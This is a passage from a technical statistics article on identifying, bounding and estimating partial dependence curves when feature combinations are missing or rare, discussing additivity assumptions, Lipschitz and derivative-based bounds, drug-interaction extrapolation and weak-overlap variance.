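$$m'(t) = \theta_C(t), \qquad \theta_C(u) = E\Big[\frac{\partial \mu(u,S)}{\partial u}\,\Big|\, T = u\Big].$$

Additivity guarantees this, since $\partial\mu/\partial t$ is then the same for every $s$ and it doesn't matter whose slopes we average.

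It remains to get from the slope to the level. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, $m(t) = m(T) + \int_T^t m'(u)\,du$ for any starting point $T$. If we let the starting point be each individual's actual exposure and take the mean, we get

$$m(t) = E[m(T)] + E\Big[\int_T^t \theta_C(u)\,du\Big].$$

A second assumption, $E[m(T)] = E[Y]$, turns this into

$$m(t) = E[Y] + E\Big[\int_T^t \theta_C(u)\,du\Big],$$

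where everything on the right comes from combinations that occur. Additive functions satisfy the second assumption too, because both sides equal the mean of $g(T)$ plus the mean of $k(S)$. (Up to a constant, the integral of $\theta_C$ is the accumulated local effects curve, or ALE, another common summary of a feature's effect.)

The formula is also consistent with the general test. For a given distribution of the features, the functions that satisfy both assumptions form a linear space. If one of these functions is zero on the data, its slope in $t$ is zero inside the band, so $\theta_C$ is zero and the function's PD is constant. The second assumption makes that constant zero.

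Their main example is the winding band again, now with an outcome:

$$Y = T^2 + T + 1 + 10S + \text{noise}, \qquad T = \sin(\pi S) + E.$$

The true curve is $m(t) = t^2 + t + 1$ because $S$ has mean zero. The slope of the regression function in $t$ is $2t + 1$ whatever the value of $S$, so $\theta_C(u) = 2u + 1$. The mean exposure is 0 and the mean squared exposure is 0.53, which makes the mean outcome 1.53. At $t = 1.3$ the formula gives

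$$m(1.3) = 1.53 + \big(1.3^2 + 1.3\big) - 0.53 = 3.99,$$

which is correct. The mean outcome among those observed at 1.3 is 8.99. An exposure that high requires $\sin(\pi S) = 1$, so everybody there has $S = \tfrac12$, which adds 5. At the other end of the range, $t = -1.3$, everybody has $S = -\tfrac12$, and the mean outcome is $-3.61$ although the true curve is at 1.39.

### Simulations and an application

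Zhang and colleagues estimate the slopes with local quadratic regressions and average them over individuals with similar exposures. For comparison, they compute the ordinary PD average from the same kind of regression with the same bandwidths, which control how large a neighbourhood each local fit uses. Besides the example above, they simulate a linear design with two covariates,

$$Y = T + 6S_1 + 6S_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad T = 2S_1 + S_2 + E,$$

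and a nonlinear one in which the exposure varies by only 0.1 in either direction once the covariates are fixed.

In all three designs, their estimates approached the true curve and its slope as the sample grew, and the confidence bands narrowed. The ordinary PD average became more unstable with larger samples, especially near the ends of the exposure range, and adjusting the bandwidths didn't fix this. The instability grew because their default bandwidths shrink as the sample grows, so the local fits reach less far into the empty region. In the nonlinear design, an existing estimator by Takatsu and Westling (2022) failed altogether because it relies on estimated conditional densities, some of which were close to zero.

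The regression function is additive in every design, so these results show only that the method works when its assumption of additivity is true.

An interaction between $T$ and $S$ can break the assumption. If the outcome in the main example gains a term $4TS$, the true curve is still $t^2 + t + 1$ because $S$ has mean zero, and it rises by 2.6 between exposures of 0.3 and 1.3. The slope for an individual is now $2t + 1 + 4S$. Exposures between 0.3 and 1.3 occur only with $S$ between 0 and 1, and $S$ averages $\tfrac12$ at each of these exposures. So $\theta_C(t)$ is $2t + 3$ there, and the formula gives a rise of 4.6, an error that more data would not remove.

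Some interactions do not prevent identification. Zhang and colleagues divide the covariates into two groups, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and allow a term of the form $q(S_1, T)\,\Phi(S_2)$ if $\Phi(S_2)$ averages to zero for every combination of $S_1$ and $T$ that occurs. The interaction then cancels out of both averages. They say it is unclear how far their condition holds beyond additive models.

They apply the method to fine-particle air pollution and deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2,132 US counties, averaged over 1990 to 2010. Without adjustment, mortality peaks at a concentration of about 8 micrograms per cubic metre and then falls. Adjusting for latitude and longitude flattens the curve but doesn't make it rise throughout. Mortality rises over the whole range only after they also adjust for eight socioeconomic covariates. The slope is then clearly positive below 8 and uncertain above 10.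 This result only weakly supports the assumption, even though a steadily rising curve is plausible for a pollutant. If, say, pollution does more harm in poor counties and those counties are also more polluted, the estimated curve could rise for the same reason as in the example with $4TS$.

A follow-up, *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments* (2025), develops an estimator of the slope that tolerates a misspecified model for either the outcome or the conditional density. It covers cases with and without overlap.

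The idea of estimating a slope first and then integrating it is older. Jiang, Fan and Fan (2010), in *Estimation in Additive Models with Highly or Nonhighly Correlated Covariates*, used it for gene-activity measurements from repeated microarray chips, where the two features $X_1$ and $X_2$ are almost identical. Backfitting, the usual method for additive models, which estimates the parts in turn until they settle, often failed to converge on such data. But the small difference $\Delta = X_1 - X_2$ still carries information, because

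$$g(X_1) \approx g(X_2) + g'(X_2)\,\Delta.$$

Among genes with the same $X_2$, the outcome changes with $\Delta$ at the rate $g'(X_2)$, and integrating the estimated rates gives $g$ up to a constant.

Jiang and colleagues also calculate that if the typical difference between the features is $b$, the effective sample size for the slope falls from $n$ to $n b^2$. With 20,000 genes and $b = 0.05$, the effective sample size is 50. At $b = 0$ it is zero, which agrees with the binary example, where additivity fails to restore identification at $\varepsilon = 0$.

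### How far additive models extrapolate

Machine-learning researchers have treated the problem as prediction under a changed distribution, which for PD is the product of the marginals. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study such shifts, where the marginal distributions barely change but the joint distribution may change a lot. They prove that sums of arbitrary functions of separate features, or of groups of features, can extrapolate to the new distribution if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned. This roughly means that no combination of the features is nearly constant. They describe their assumptions as "stylized".

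An ordinary covariance matrix can't settle the matter for every distribution. In the two-block distribution the correlation is 0.75, which is far from collinear, and yet the difference of the two indicators is zero on the data and not zero under independence. We need instead the largest correlation between any function of $X_S$ and any function of $X_C$, which statisticians call the maximal correlation, $R$. Suppose a fitted additive model differs from an additive $m^*$ by $g(x_S) + k(x_C)$, where both parts have mean zero. (A constant error would change nothing below.) Its mean squared error on the data satisfies

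$$E\big[(g(X_S) + k(X_C))^2\big] \ge (1 - R)\,\big(E[g(X_S)^2] + E[k(X_C)^2]\big).$$

The bracket on the right is the mean squared error under independence, where the two parts are uncorrelated. Replacing the data distribution with the product of its marginals can therefore multiply the error by at most $1/(1-R)$. The squared error of the PD, averaged over $x_S$, satisfies the same bound.

For two jointly normal features, $R$ is the absolute value of their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 10, whereas the overlap weight at the point $(2,-2)$ was about $2 \times 10^{15}$. This difference shows how much assuming additivity can help if the assumption is true. In the binary example with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the factor is 500, and in the two-block distribution $R$ is 1 and there is no bound.

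*Engression* (2023), a paper on a different approach to extrapolation, points out that Dong and Ma's result concerns average performance and assumes that the marginals don't shift substantially. Neither is much of a limitation for PD, because the PD is an average and the marginals don't shift at all. But the guarantee doesn't cover individual predictions or the curve at a single $x_S$.

### Allowing for interactions

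Additivity is often doubtful in the cases where people want to extrapolate. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) proves that if the outcome model is additive, the effect of intervening on several variables at once can be identified from observational data and experiments that changed one variable at a time. It also cites evidence that environmental threats often reinforce one another, so additive models systematically underestimated extinction risk.

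A similar problem arises with drugs. Laboratories have plenty of data on single drugs but can test only a fraction of all combinations. The data then lie along the axes, with at most one dose above zero. Additivity is enough here: the prediction for two drugs is the sum of the two separate effects. To allow for interactions as well, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, assume the form

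$$Y = \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k^\top X + h_k(\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and the second sum always increases with $\varepsilon$. The noise is inside the nonlinear functions $g_k$, an idea they take from *Engression*. It therefore pushes the arguments of these functions beyond the values that the features alone would produce.

For example, let $Y = g(\beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \varepsilon)$, and suppose that either drug alone raises the median outcome to the 84th percentile of the untreated outcomes. That is one standard deviation of the noise, so each drug shifts the argument of $g$ by 1. Both drugs together shift it by 2, so the median outcome should be at about the 98th percentile of the untreated outcomes. The untreated outcomes vary enough to include this value of $g$, which neither drug reaches alone. If $g$ is the exponential function,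 the median is 1 without treatment, 2.7 with one drug and 7.4 with both. Adding the two separate increases would give only 4.4.

The argument fails if the noise is added to the outcome, as in most regression models, because the spread then contains no information about $g$. The general theorem also requires that each $g_k$ be a sum of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, and that different interaction terms respond to extreme noise at different rates. Without such conditions, two models with different interacting features can produce the same data along the axes. Šola and colleagues acknowledge that their neural-network implementation does not enforce all the assumptions.

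They trained their model on single-drug measurements from two cancer screens, O'Neil and ALMANAC, and tested it on drug combinations. The outcome was the share of tumour cells that survived. The mean squared errors, in units of the variance of the training outcomes, were:

| Screen | Model with interactions | Additive neural network | Ordinary neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Neil | 1.05 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
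| ALMANAC | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Allowing interactions improved predictions a lot in the first screen and worsened them somewhat in the second. Even the lower error on O'Neil is as large as the variance of the single-drug outcomes, so the predictions are still poor. In eight tests on the settings of machine-learning models, each with 39 training points, the model with interactions beat the additive network seven times.

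### What data can reject

With unlimited data we would know $m^*$ on the support of the features and could check whether any function in $\mathcal F$ agrees with it there. If none does, the restriction is false. If some $f$ in $\mathcal F$ agrees, so does $f + h$ for every $h$ that is zero on the support, even when $f + h$ is not in $\mathcal F$. Data can therefore reject a restriction but can't confirm that it holds outside the support.

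Zhang and colleagues suggest a check of additivity that doesn't need overlap. In an additive model the slope $\partial\mu/\partial t$ is the same for every $s$, so they propose measuring how far the estimated slopes at each $t$ depart from their average. A formal test would need the distribution of this statistic, which they leave to future work. With a large sample, the check would detect the interaction $4TS$, because at an exposure of 1, $S$ ranges from about 0.25 to 0.75 and the slope from about 4 to 6. But no sample, however large, could reveal an interaction that is zero throughout the band and begins just outside it.

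In some data sets, additivity cannot be tested. The city has three mean rents and an additive model has three coefficients, so the model can fit any three means.

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, use a similar example to study which function a model learns. The true function is the product $x_1x_2$ of two features that each equal $-1$ or $1$, but the training data contain only points where at least one feature equals 1. On those points the product equals $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, so a pure interaction and an additive function fit the data equally well. If the three combinations in the training data are equally common, the true PD contrast for the first feature is $\tfrac23$, while the additive function has a contrast of 2.

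They report that, when features are binary, several kinds of model, including transformers, converge to the additive function as the number of features goes to infinity. This shared bias toward simple functions is one reason why agreement among models is weak evidence.

Šola and colleagues could tell that interactions mattered more in one drug screen than in the other only because both screens had also tested combinations. They say that single-feature data are a poor guide to whether their own model has the right number of interaction terms, and they recommend checking its predictions on new combinations.

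## Bounds under weaker restrictions

Additivity can determine the whole PD curve despite large gaps in the data, but a weaker assumption is easier to defend. A weaker assumption usually allows more than one curve. If it still confines them all to an interval at each $x_S$, the PD is partially identified. The interval is sharp if every value in it is the PD at $x_S$ of some regression function that fits the data and satisfies the assumption. Unlike a confidence interval, a sharp interval doesn't shrink to a point as the sample grows.

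### A bounded outcome

Suppose the mean outcome always lies between two known numbers $\ell$ and $u$. Let $O(x_S)$ be the set of $X_C$ values that occur together with $x_S$, and let $p(x_S)$ be the share of the population whose $X_C$ lies outside it. The data determine the first part of the PD, and the range limits the rest:

$$\int_{O(x_S)} m^*(x_S,x_C)\,dP(x_C) + \ell\,p(x_S) \;\le\; v_S(x_S) \;\le\; \int_{O(x_S)} m^*(x_S,x_C)\,dP(x_C) + u\,p(x_S).$$

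The width of the bounds is $(u-\ell)\,p(x_S)$. If every kind of flat in the city has a mean rent between 500 and 1,500 euros, the PD without a lift is between 700 and 1,200 euros. The PD with a lift is 1,100 euros, so the effect of a lift could be from −100 to 400 euros.

In the binary example at $\varepsilon = 0$, with outcomes in $[0,1]$, the unknown means $a$ and $b$ can each take any value from 0 to 1. The PD is $a/2$ at $X_1 = 0$, so it lies in $[0,\tfrac12]$, and $(b+1)/2$ at $X_1 = 1$, so it lies in $[\tfrac12,1]$. The contrast can be anything from 0 to 1. These bounds rule out a negative effect, but they allow both an outcome that equals the first feature and one that equals the second.

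The intervals are more useful when few combinations are missing. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) studies a binary treatment with outcomes between 0 and 1. The width of its interval for the average effect is the share of people who can't receive the treatment plus the share who can't avoid it. If each share is 5%, the width is 0.1, which may be narrow enough to determine the sign of the effect. Older bounds by Manski (1990) and Robins (1989) also allow for unmeasured confounding, and always include zero. Knowing that the outcome is bounded helps little for the winding band of the simulated exposure $T = \sin(\pi S) + E$. On average over the exposure range, 77% of the $S$ values never occur with a given exposure, so the interval covers about three quarters of the outcome range.

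Knowing the direction of an effect can help more than knowing the range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) mentions monotonicity, which is an assumption of this kind. If neither a lift nor a taller building ever lowers the mean rent, the mean rent for flats in tall buildings without a lift must be between 900 and 1,200 euros. The lift's effect is then between 50 and 200 euros. The decision tree's estimate of 50 is at the lower end of this interval, and the linear model's estimate of 100 is inside it.

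### A limit on the slope

With continuous features we can instead limit how fast the regression function changes. The Lipschitz condition says that for some number $L$,

$$|m^*(x) - m^*(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

If $m^*$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, then its value at a combination of feature values $x$ outside the support differs from $m^*(x_0)$ by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x_0$, for any point $x_0$ in the support. Each $x_0$ gives an interval, and $m^*(x)$ must lie in all of them.

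Take the two-block distribution and suppose $m^*$ is constant on the support. For a missing combination with $x_1 < \tfrac12 < x_2$, the nearest data are either straight below, at distance $x_2 - \tfrac12$, or straight to the right, at distance $\tfrac12 - x_1$. The possible values at that combination span $2L$ times the smaller distance. To get the width for the PD, we average over $x_2$. With $a = \tfrac12 - x_1$,

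$$2L\int_0^{1/2} \min(a, t)\,dt = L\,a(1-a) = L\big(\tfrac14 - x_1^2\big).$$

The bounds have width $0.25L$ at $x_1 = 0$, $0.1875L$ at $x_1 = \tfrac14$ and zero at $x_1 = \tfrac12$, where the curve reaches the other block. If we assumed only that the outcome is bounded, the width would be half the outcome range at every $x_1 < \tfrac12$.

The bounds are widest when the function is constant. If $m^*(x) = L x_1$ on the support, the support point directly below $(0, x_2)$ restricts the value there to between $-L(x_2 - \tfrac12)$ and $L(x_2 - \tfrac12)$, but the point to the right, $(\tfrac12, x_2)$, rules out negative values. The width for the PD at $x_1 = 0$ falls to $0.125L$. For this reason, *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the interval from the nearest anchor, which isn't sharp in general, from the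 sharp interval obtained by intersecting over all anchors.

The intersection also stays sharp after averaging. Its upper limit, as a function of $x$, satisfies the Lipschitz condition and agrees with $m^*$ on the data, so it could be the true regression function. The PD of this function is the upper end of the interval at every $x_S$ at once. Khan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the problem of using data collected under one rule for choosing actions to estimate how well another rule would perform.

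Subtracting the ends of two intervals can still exaggerate the uncertainty about a contrast. In the constant example, the curve can change by at most $0.125L$ between $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = \tfrac14$, because the value at each missing combination can change by at most $L/4$ over that distance and only half of the $x_2$ values are missing. Subtracting the interval ends gives a looser bound of about $0.22L$.

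Choosing $L$ is the difficult part, and the choice also depends on how our distance measure weighs, say, a year of age against a kilogram of weight. We can sometimes tell from data that a value is too small, because $m^*$ may already be steeper than that on the support, but we can't confirm from data that a value is large enough.

Khan and colleagues tried several values of $L$ on a data set about yeast proteins, with eight features scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and an outcome of 0 or 1. With $L = 1$, the fitted model broke the limit in nearly every sample of 2,000, so no interval existed. With $L = 5$, the intervals contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 98.4% of samples of 10,000. But intervals based only on the outcome's range did so in 99.2%. Khan and colleagues point out that $L = 5$ is a weak restriction because it allows the mean outcome to go from 0 to 1 when one feature changes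 by 0.2.

An analyst can report how the conclusion changes with $L$ rather than commit to a single value. Koo and colleagues reanalyse the relation between mixtures of pesticides and high blood pressure in mothers, where five of the seven pesticide classes have a correlation above 0.8 with another class. Methods that assume overlap yield apparently protective associations, but these are no longer supported if the outcome is allowed to vary even modestly beyond the region with adequate data.

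### Limits taken from the data

Pfister and Bühlmann replace the chosen $L$ with the slopes that occur in the data. Let $\mathcal D$ be the support and $\mathcal X$ a convex domain on which $m^*$ has values everywhere, as their Markov kernel ensures. For PD, $\mathcal X$ has to contain every pairing of $X_S$ and $X_C$ values. Write $D_v^q m^*$ for the $q$-th derivative of $m^*$ in the direction $v$. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that for every direction $v$ and every $x$ in $\mathcal X$,

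$$\inf_{z \in \mathcal D} D_v^q m^*(z) \;\le\; D_v^q m^*(x) \;\le\; \sup_{z \in \mathcal D} D_v^q m^*(z).$$

For $q = 1$, this means that in any given direction, the function never rises or falls faster off the support than it does somewhere on it. For $q = 2$, the same holds for its curvature. They describe the assumption as ruling out unexpected behavior of these derivatives outside the observed range.

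Taylor's theorem turns this into bounds. For an anchor $x_0$ in $\mathcal D$, let $r$ be its distance from $x$ and $v$ the direction from $x_0$ to $x$. Stopping the Taylor expansion before the $q$-th derivative gives the approximation

$$A(x_0, x) = m^*(x_0) + r\,D_v m^*(x_0) + \dots + \frac{r^{q-1}}{(q-1)!}\,D_v^{q-1} m^*(x_0),$$

which for $q = 1$ is just $m^*(x_0)$. If $M_v$ is the largest $q$-th derivative in the direction $v$ on the support, the upper bound is

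$$B^{\mathrm{up}}(x) = \inf_{x_0 \in \mathcal D}\Big(A(x_0, x) + \frac{r^q}{q!}\,M_v\Big).$$

The lower bound $B^{\mathrm{lo}}$ uses the smallest $q$-th derivative instead of the largest, and the supremum over anchors instead of the infimum.

Suppose a single feature takes values only in $[0, 1]$ and $[2, 3]$, and the observed slopes range from 0 to 3. Suppose also that $m^*(1) = 2$ and $m^*(2) = 4$. With $q = 1$, the anchor at 1 bounds $m^*(1.5)$ between 2 and 3.5, and the anchor at 2 bounds it between 2.5 and 4. Together, they bound it between 2.5 and 3.5. If $m^*(2)$ were 5, the function would have to rise at the maximum observed slope across the whole gap, and both bounds would equal 3.5.

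Theorem 1 in their 2024 preprint has two parts. The first is that the bounds are valid, meaning that any function that agrees with $m^*$ on the support and respects the derivative limits lies between $B^{\mathrm{lo}}$ and $B^{\mathrm{up}}$ everywhere. To prove this, they use Taylor's theorem to expand the function around an anchor. The remainder depends on the $q$-th derivative at some unknown point between the anchor and $x$, and the assumption limits that derivative wherever the point is. Every anchor therefore gives a valid bound, so the tightest of these bounds is also valid.

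By the second part, if $\mathcal X$ is compact, smooth functions that respect the derivative limits can come arbitrarily close to the upper bound at all points simultaneously, and likewise for the lower bound.

For $q = 1$ the second part is right, and we can see why by writing $s(w)$ for the largest value of $\nabla m^*(z)\cdot w$ over the support, i.e. the most the function may rise over a step $w$. Then

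$$B^{\mathrm{up}}(x) = \inf_{x_0\in\mathcal D}\big(m^*(x_0) + s(x - x_0)\big), \qquad s(w + w') \le s(w) + s(w').$$

The inequality implies that $B^{\mathrm{up}}$ rises by at most $s(w')$ over any step $w'$, so it also satisfies the slope limits. It may have kinks, but slight smoothing removes them.

For $q = 2$ the second part is false. Suppose one feature has support $[-3,-1]\cup[1,3]$, $m^*$ and its slope are zero at $-1$ and $1$, and the second derivative of $m^*$ ranges over $[-1,1]$ on the support. The Taylor bound at 0 is $\tfrac12$. To reach it, $m^*$ would have to curve upwards at the maximum rate from both sides and then turn down abruptly at 0, which the limit on downward curvature forbids. The highest value $m^*$ can reach at 0 is $\tfrac14$. The proof differentiates a piecewise polynomial piece by piece without accounting for the jumps between the pieces. Second-order bounds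 are still valid, but they can be wider than necessary.

### Estimation and experiments

The estimation procedure, which Pfister and Bühlmann call Xtrapolation, works with any regression method because it uses only the fitted values at the sample points. It first estimates the derivatives at those points. A random forest, which they modify so that each split looks for groups of points that a polynomial fits well, determines which observations count as neighbours. A weighted polynomial fit to the neighbours then gives the derivative. With $\hat g_k$ as the estimated gradient at observation $k$, the first-order upper bound is

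$$\hat B^{\mathrm{up}}(x) = \min_i\Big(\hat m(X^{(i)}) + \max_k\, \hat g_k\cdot\big(x - X^{(i)}\big)\Big).$$

If the estimated lower bound exceeds the upper one, the procedure replaces both with their average. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the estimated bounds converge if the fitted function and its derivatives converge uniformly on the support and the sample fills the support. They don't prove that their forest-based derivatives converge uniformly. The procedure gives first-order bounds for any number of features, but higher-order bounds only for a single feature.

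In their simulations, the features are uniform on part of $[-2,2]^d$, with $d$ equal to 2 or 8, and each feature has one of four unit-length intervals missing. The true function is piecewise linear in the first feature and doesn't depend on the others. Its slope in the missing interval always equals one of the observed slopes, so the assumption holds by construction. As the sample grew from 100 to 1,600, the estimated bounds approached the correct ones for random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, but not for linear regression, which can't fit a piecewise linear function.

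In the two-feature simulations with 1,600 observations, the correct bounds coincided off the support in 22 of 50 cases, so the assumption identified the function there. The plain regression methods disagreed off the support, but the midpoints of their bounds nearly agreed. The distance between the bounds, divided by the noise level, also indicated bad predictions better than the distance to the nearest observation did. Errors stayed low for about three quarters of the test points when the points were sorted by the width of the bounds, but only for the half on the support when they were sorted by distance to the nearest observation, after which errors rose sharply.

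These results provide little information about PD, however. The support in every simulation is a product set, so the ground-truth PD at observed values needs no extrapolation. The gaps are in the range of single features, and the function has no interactions.

The two applications to real data have a similar limitation, because they test extrapolation beyond the observed range of one measurement, not to pairs of familiar values that never occur together. One predicts the dry mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown, and the other predicts the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from body measurements. Pfister and Bühlmann divided each data set into eight parts, either at random or by ranges of crown area or shell length, and predicted each part from the other seven. Standard 80% prediction intervals had about the right coverage for the random parts but too little for some of the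 ranges. Intervals based on the extrapolation bounds avoided this shortfall but were somewhat too wide. Pfister and Bühlmann take this as evidence that their assumption holds in both data sets, though they say it can't be checked in general.

### Bounds for the partial dependence

Pfister and Bühlmann discuss dose-response curves, which have the same form as PD. They propose applying the derivative assumption to the finished curve, to extend the curve to treatment values that never occur. To deal with missing combinations, we instead have to apply the assumption to $m^*$ before averaging. The following derivation is not in their paper.

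The first part of their theorem puts $m^*(x_S,x_C)$ between the two bounds for every $x_C$, and averaging preserves the order:

$$\int B^{\mathrm{lo}}(x_S,x_C)\,dP(x_C) \;\le\; v_S(x_S) \;\le\; \int B^{\mathrm{up}}(x_S,x_C)\,dP(x_C).$$

Combinations on the support add nothing to the width, because both bounds equal $m^*$ there. We can estimate the two integrals by estimating both bounds at each altered row of the PD calculation and averaging each bound over these rows.

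As an example, let $m^*(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ under the two-block distribution. On the support, the slope in each feature ranges from 0 to 1. For a missing combination with $x_1 < \tfrac12 < x_2$, the anchor below has the value $x_1/2$, and the function can rise from there by at most $x_2 - \tfrac12$. The anchor to the right has the value $x_2/2$, and the function can fall from there by at most $\tfrac12 - x_1$. No other anchor narrows the interval further. Averaging over $x_2$, and treating the other empty block in the same way, gives these first-order bounds:

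| $x_1$ | Lower bound for the PD | Upper bound for the PD | True PD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.359 | 0.453 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Even with half of the combinations missing, the bounds imply that the curve rises by 0.375 to 0.625 from one end to the other.

The intervals are sharp for $q = 1$ if we allow functions with kinks. The upper bound $B^{\mathrm{up}}$ satisfies the slope limits and agrees with $m^*$ on the data, so its PD is a possible ground-truth PD, and the same is true of $B^{\mathrm{lo}}$. Weighted averages of the two functions give every value in between. This argument fails for $q = 2$, as the example with the gap from $-1$ to $1$ shows, and the averaged interval may be too wide.

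### How the assumption fails

If $m^*$ is constant on the two blocks, all observed slopes are zero. Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption then forces the function to be constant everywhere, and the interval for the PD shrinks to a point, where a chosen limit $L$ would have left a width of up to $0.25L$. But suppose $m^*$ is zero on the blocks and equals

$$16\,\big(\tfrac12 - x_1\big)^2\big(x_2 - \tfrac12\big)^2$$

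on the empty block with $x_1 < \tfrac12 < x_2$. The function and its slope are continuous, and it climbs to 1 in the far corner. The true PD at $x_1 = 0$ is $\tfrac16$, while the bounds say that it is exactly zero. An interaction that begins only in the empty region leaves no trace in the observed slopes, so the narrowest intervals can be the most misleading.

Such interactions are plausible. In the city, having to use the stairs may matter a great deal in a building with ten floors but hardly at all in one with two. We could multiply the observed slope limits by a safety factor, but this changes nothing if all the observed slopes are zero, and otherwise we have to choose the factor ourselves, as we do with $L$.

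The method also needs a support that extends in every direction. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, $m^* = x_1$ and $m^* = x_2$ produce the same data. Both satisfy the assumption, and the two bounds coincide in each case. But the PD for $X_1$ is a rising line in the first case and flat in the second. The bounds depend on slopes across the diagonal, and the data contain no information about those slopes. The single-drug data of Šola and colleagues have the same problem, because they lie only along the axes. For additive models in which the covariates fix the exposure completely, Zhang and colleagues derive separate bounds on the curve and its slope.

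*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) raises a further objection, that a framework with a bounded support may be too restrictive in practice because regions with few data points require extrapolation even inside the support. For example, if two normal features have correlation 0.9, the bounds would have zero width everywhere with unlimited data, but in a real sample the estimated bounds near $(2,-2)$ can be far apart.

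## Estimating the curve when some feature combinations are rare

Even when overlap holds and the curve is identified, some feature combinations in the PD average may be so rare that a sample of realistic size contains few or none of them. With such weak overlap, the estimated curve can be far from the true one.

### Five observations in a cell

In the binary example, where the two features differ with probability $\varepsilon$, the PD at $X_1 = 1$ is the average of the mean outcomes at $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The natural estimate is the average of the two sample means. If individual outcomes vary around their means with variance 1, the variance of this estimate in a sample of $n$ is about

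$$\frac14\left(\frac{1}{n\varepsilon/2} + \frac{1}{n(1-\varepsilon)/2}\right) = \frac{1}{2n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and independent features ($\varepsilon = \tfrac12$), about 250 observations fall in each cell and the standard error is about 0.045. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, only about five fall in the cell $(1,0)$, and the standard error is 0.225. Reducing it to 0.045 would take about 25,000 observations. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, about 61% of samples of 1,000 have no observation at $(1,0)$, so the cell's average cannot be computed.

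Assuming additivity doesn't help here, because the four cell means and a linear regression without an interaction both rely on the same few people whose features differ. With either method, the standard error of the contrast between $X_1 = 1$ and $X_1 = 0$ is $1/\sqrt{n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$, about 0.32 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

Machine-learning methods usually avoid such noisy estimates by pooling, which replaces the noise with bias. Suppose the true means are 0 at $(1,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$, so that the PD at $X_1 = 1$ is 0.5. A decision tree that splits on $X_1$ first, and whose leaves must hold at least ten observations, can't give the five people at $(1,0)$ a separate leaf. It pools them with the 495 or so at $(1,1)$ and predicts 0.99 for both groups, so its PD is also 0.99. Only one person in 200 is at $(1,0)$, so the pooling raises the mean squared prediction error by only about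 0.005, against a noise variance of 1, but the PD gives that combination a weight of one half.

### Correlated normal features

The variance formula for marginal integration in Kong, Linton and Xia's paper lets us work out the cost of correlation for continuous features. With constant noise, the variance of the estimate at $x_S$ is proportional to $\int f_C(x_C)^2 / f(x_S,x_C)\,dx_C$. For independent features with the same marginals, this integral would be $1/f_S(x_S)$. The ratio of the two is

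$$V(x_S) = f_S(x_S)\int \frac{f_C(x_C)^2}{f(x_S,x_C)}\,dx_C = \int w(x_S,x_C)\,f_C(x_C)\,dx_C,$$

the average of the overlap weight $w$ over the marginal distribution of $X_C$. What follows is a calculation from this formula and does not appear in their paper, which assumes a density that is strictly positive on a bounded cube.

For two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the integrand is the exponential of a quadratic in $x_2$, and completing the square gives

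$$V(x_1) = \frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{1-2\rho^2}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\rho^2x_1^2}{1-2\rho^2}\right).$$

| Correlation | $V(0)$ | $V(1)$ | $V(2)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.75 | 7.84 |
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 4.38 | 207 |
| 0.7 | 3.61 | $1.6\times10^{11}$ | $1.3\times10^{43}$ |

At a correlation of 0.6, a sample of 5,000 estimates the curve at $x_1 = 2$ about as precisely as a sample of 24 would if the features were independent. Once the correlation reaches $1/\sqrt2$ (about 0.707), the integral diverges, so $V$ is infinite at every $x_1$. At that correlation, the variance of $X_2$ among people with the same $x_1$ is half its variance in the whole population.

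When $V$ is infinite, the curve can still be identified and its estimate can still be finite, but the error shrinks more slowly than the usual rate as the sample grows, unless we restrict $m^*$ further. A correlation of 0.9 shows why. Of the observations with $x_1 = 2$, 99.7% have $X_2$ between 0.49 and 3.11. Only 31% of the population has $X_2$ in that range, and the PD at 2 also depends on the mean outcome at $x_1 = 2$ for the $X_2$ values of the other 69%.

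With several jointly normal features, $\rho$ becomes the correlation between $X_S$ and its best linear prediction from all the remaining features. Suppose ten features are independent of one another and each has a correlation of 0.25 with $X_S$. Together they explain $10 \cdot 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the variance of $X_S$, so $\rho$ is about 0.79 and $V$ is infinite, even though no two features have a correlation above 0.25.

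Correlation between normal features is less of a problem if we know the form of $m^*$. If $m^*$ is linear and we fit a linear model, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the variance of the estimated slope by only $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 1.6 at $\rho = 0.6$ and 5.3 at $\rho = 0.9$.

### What flexible models predict in sparse regions

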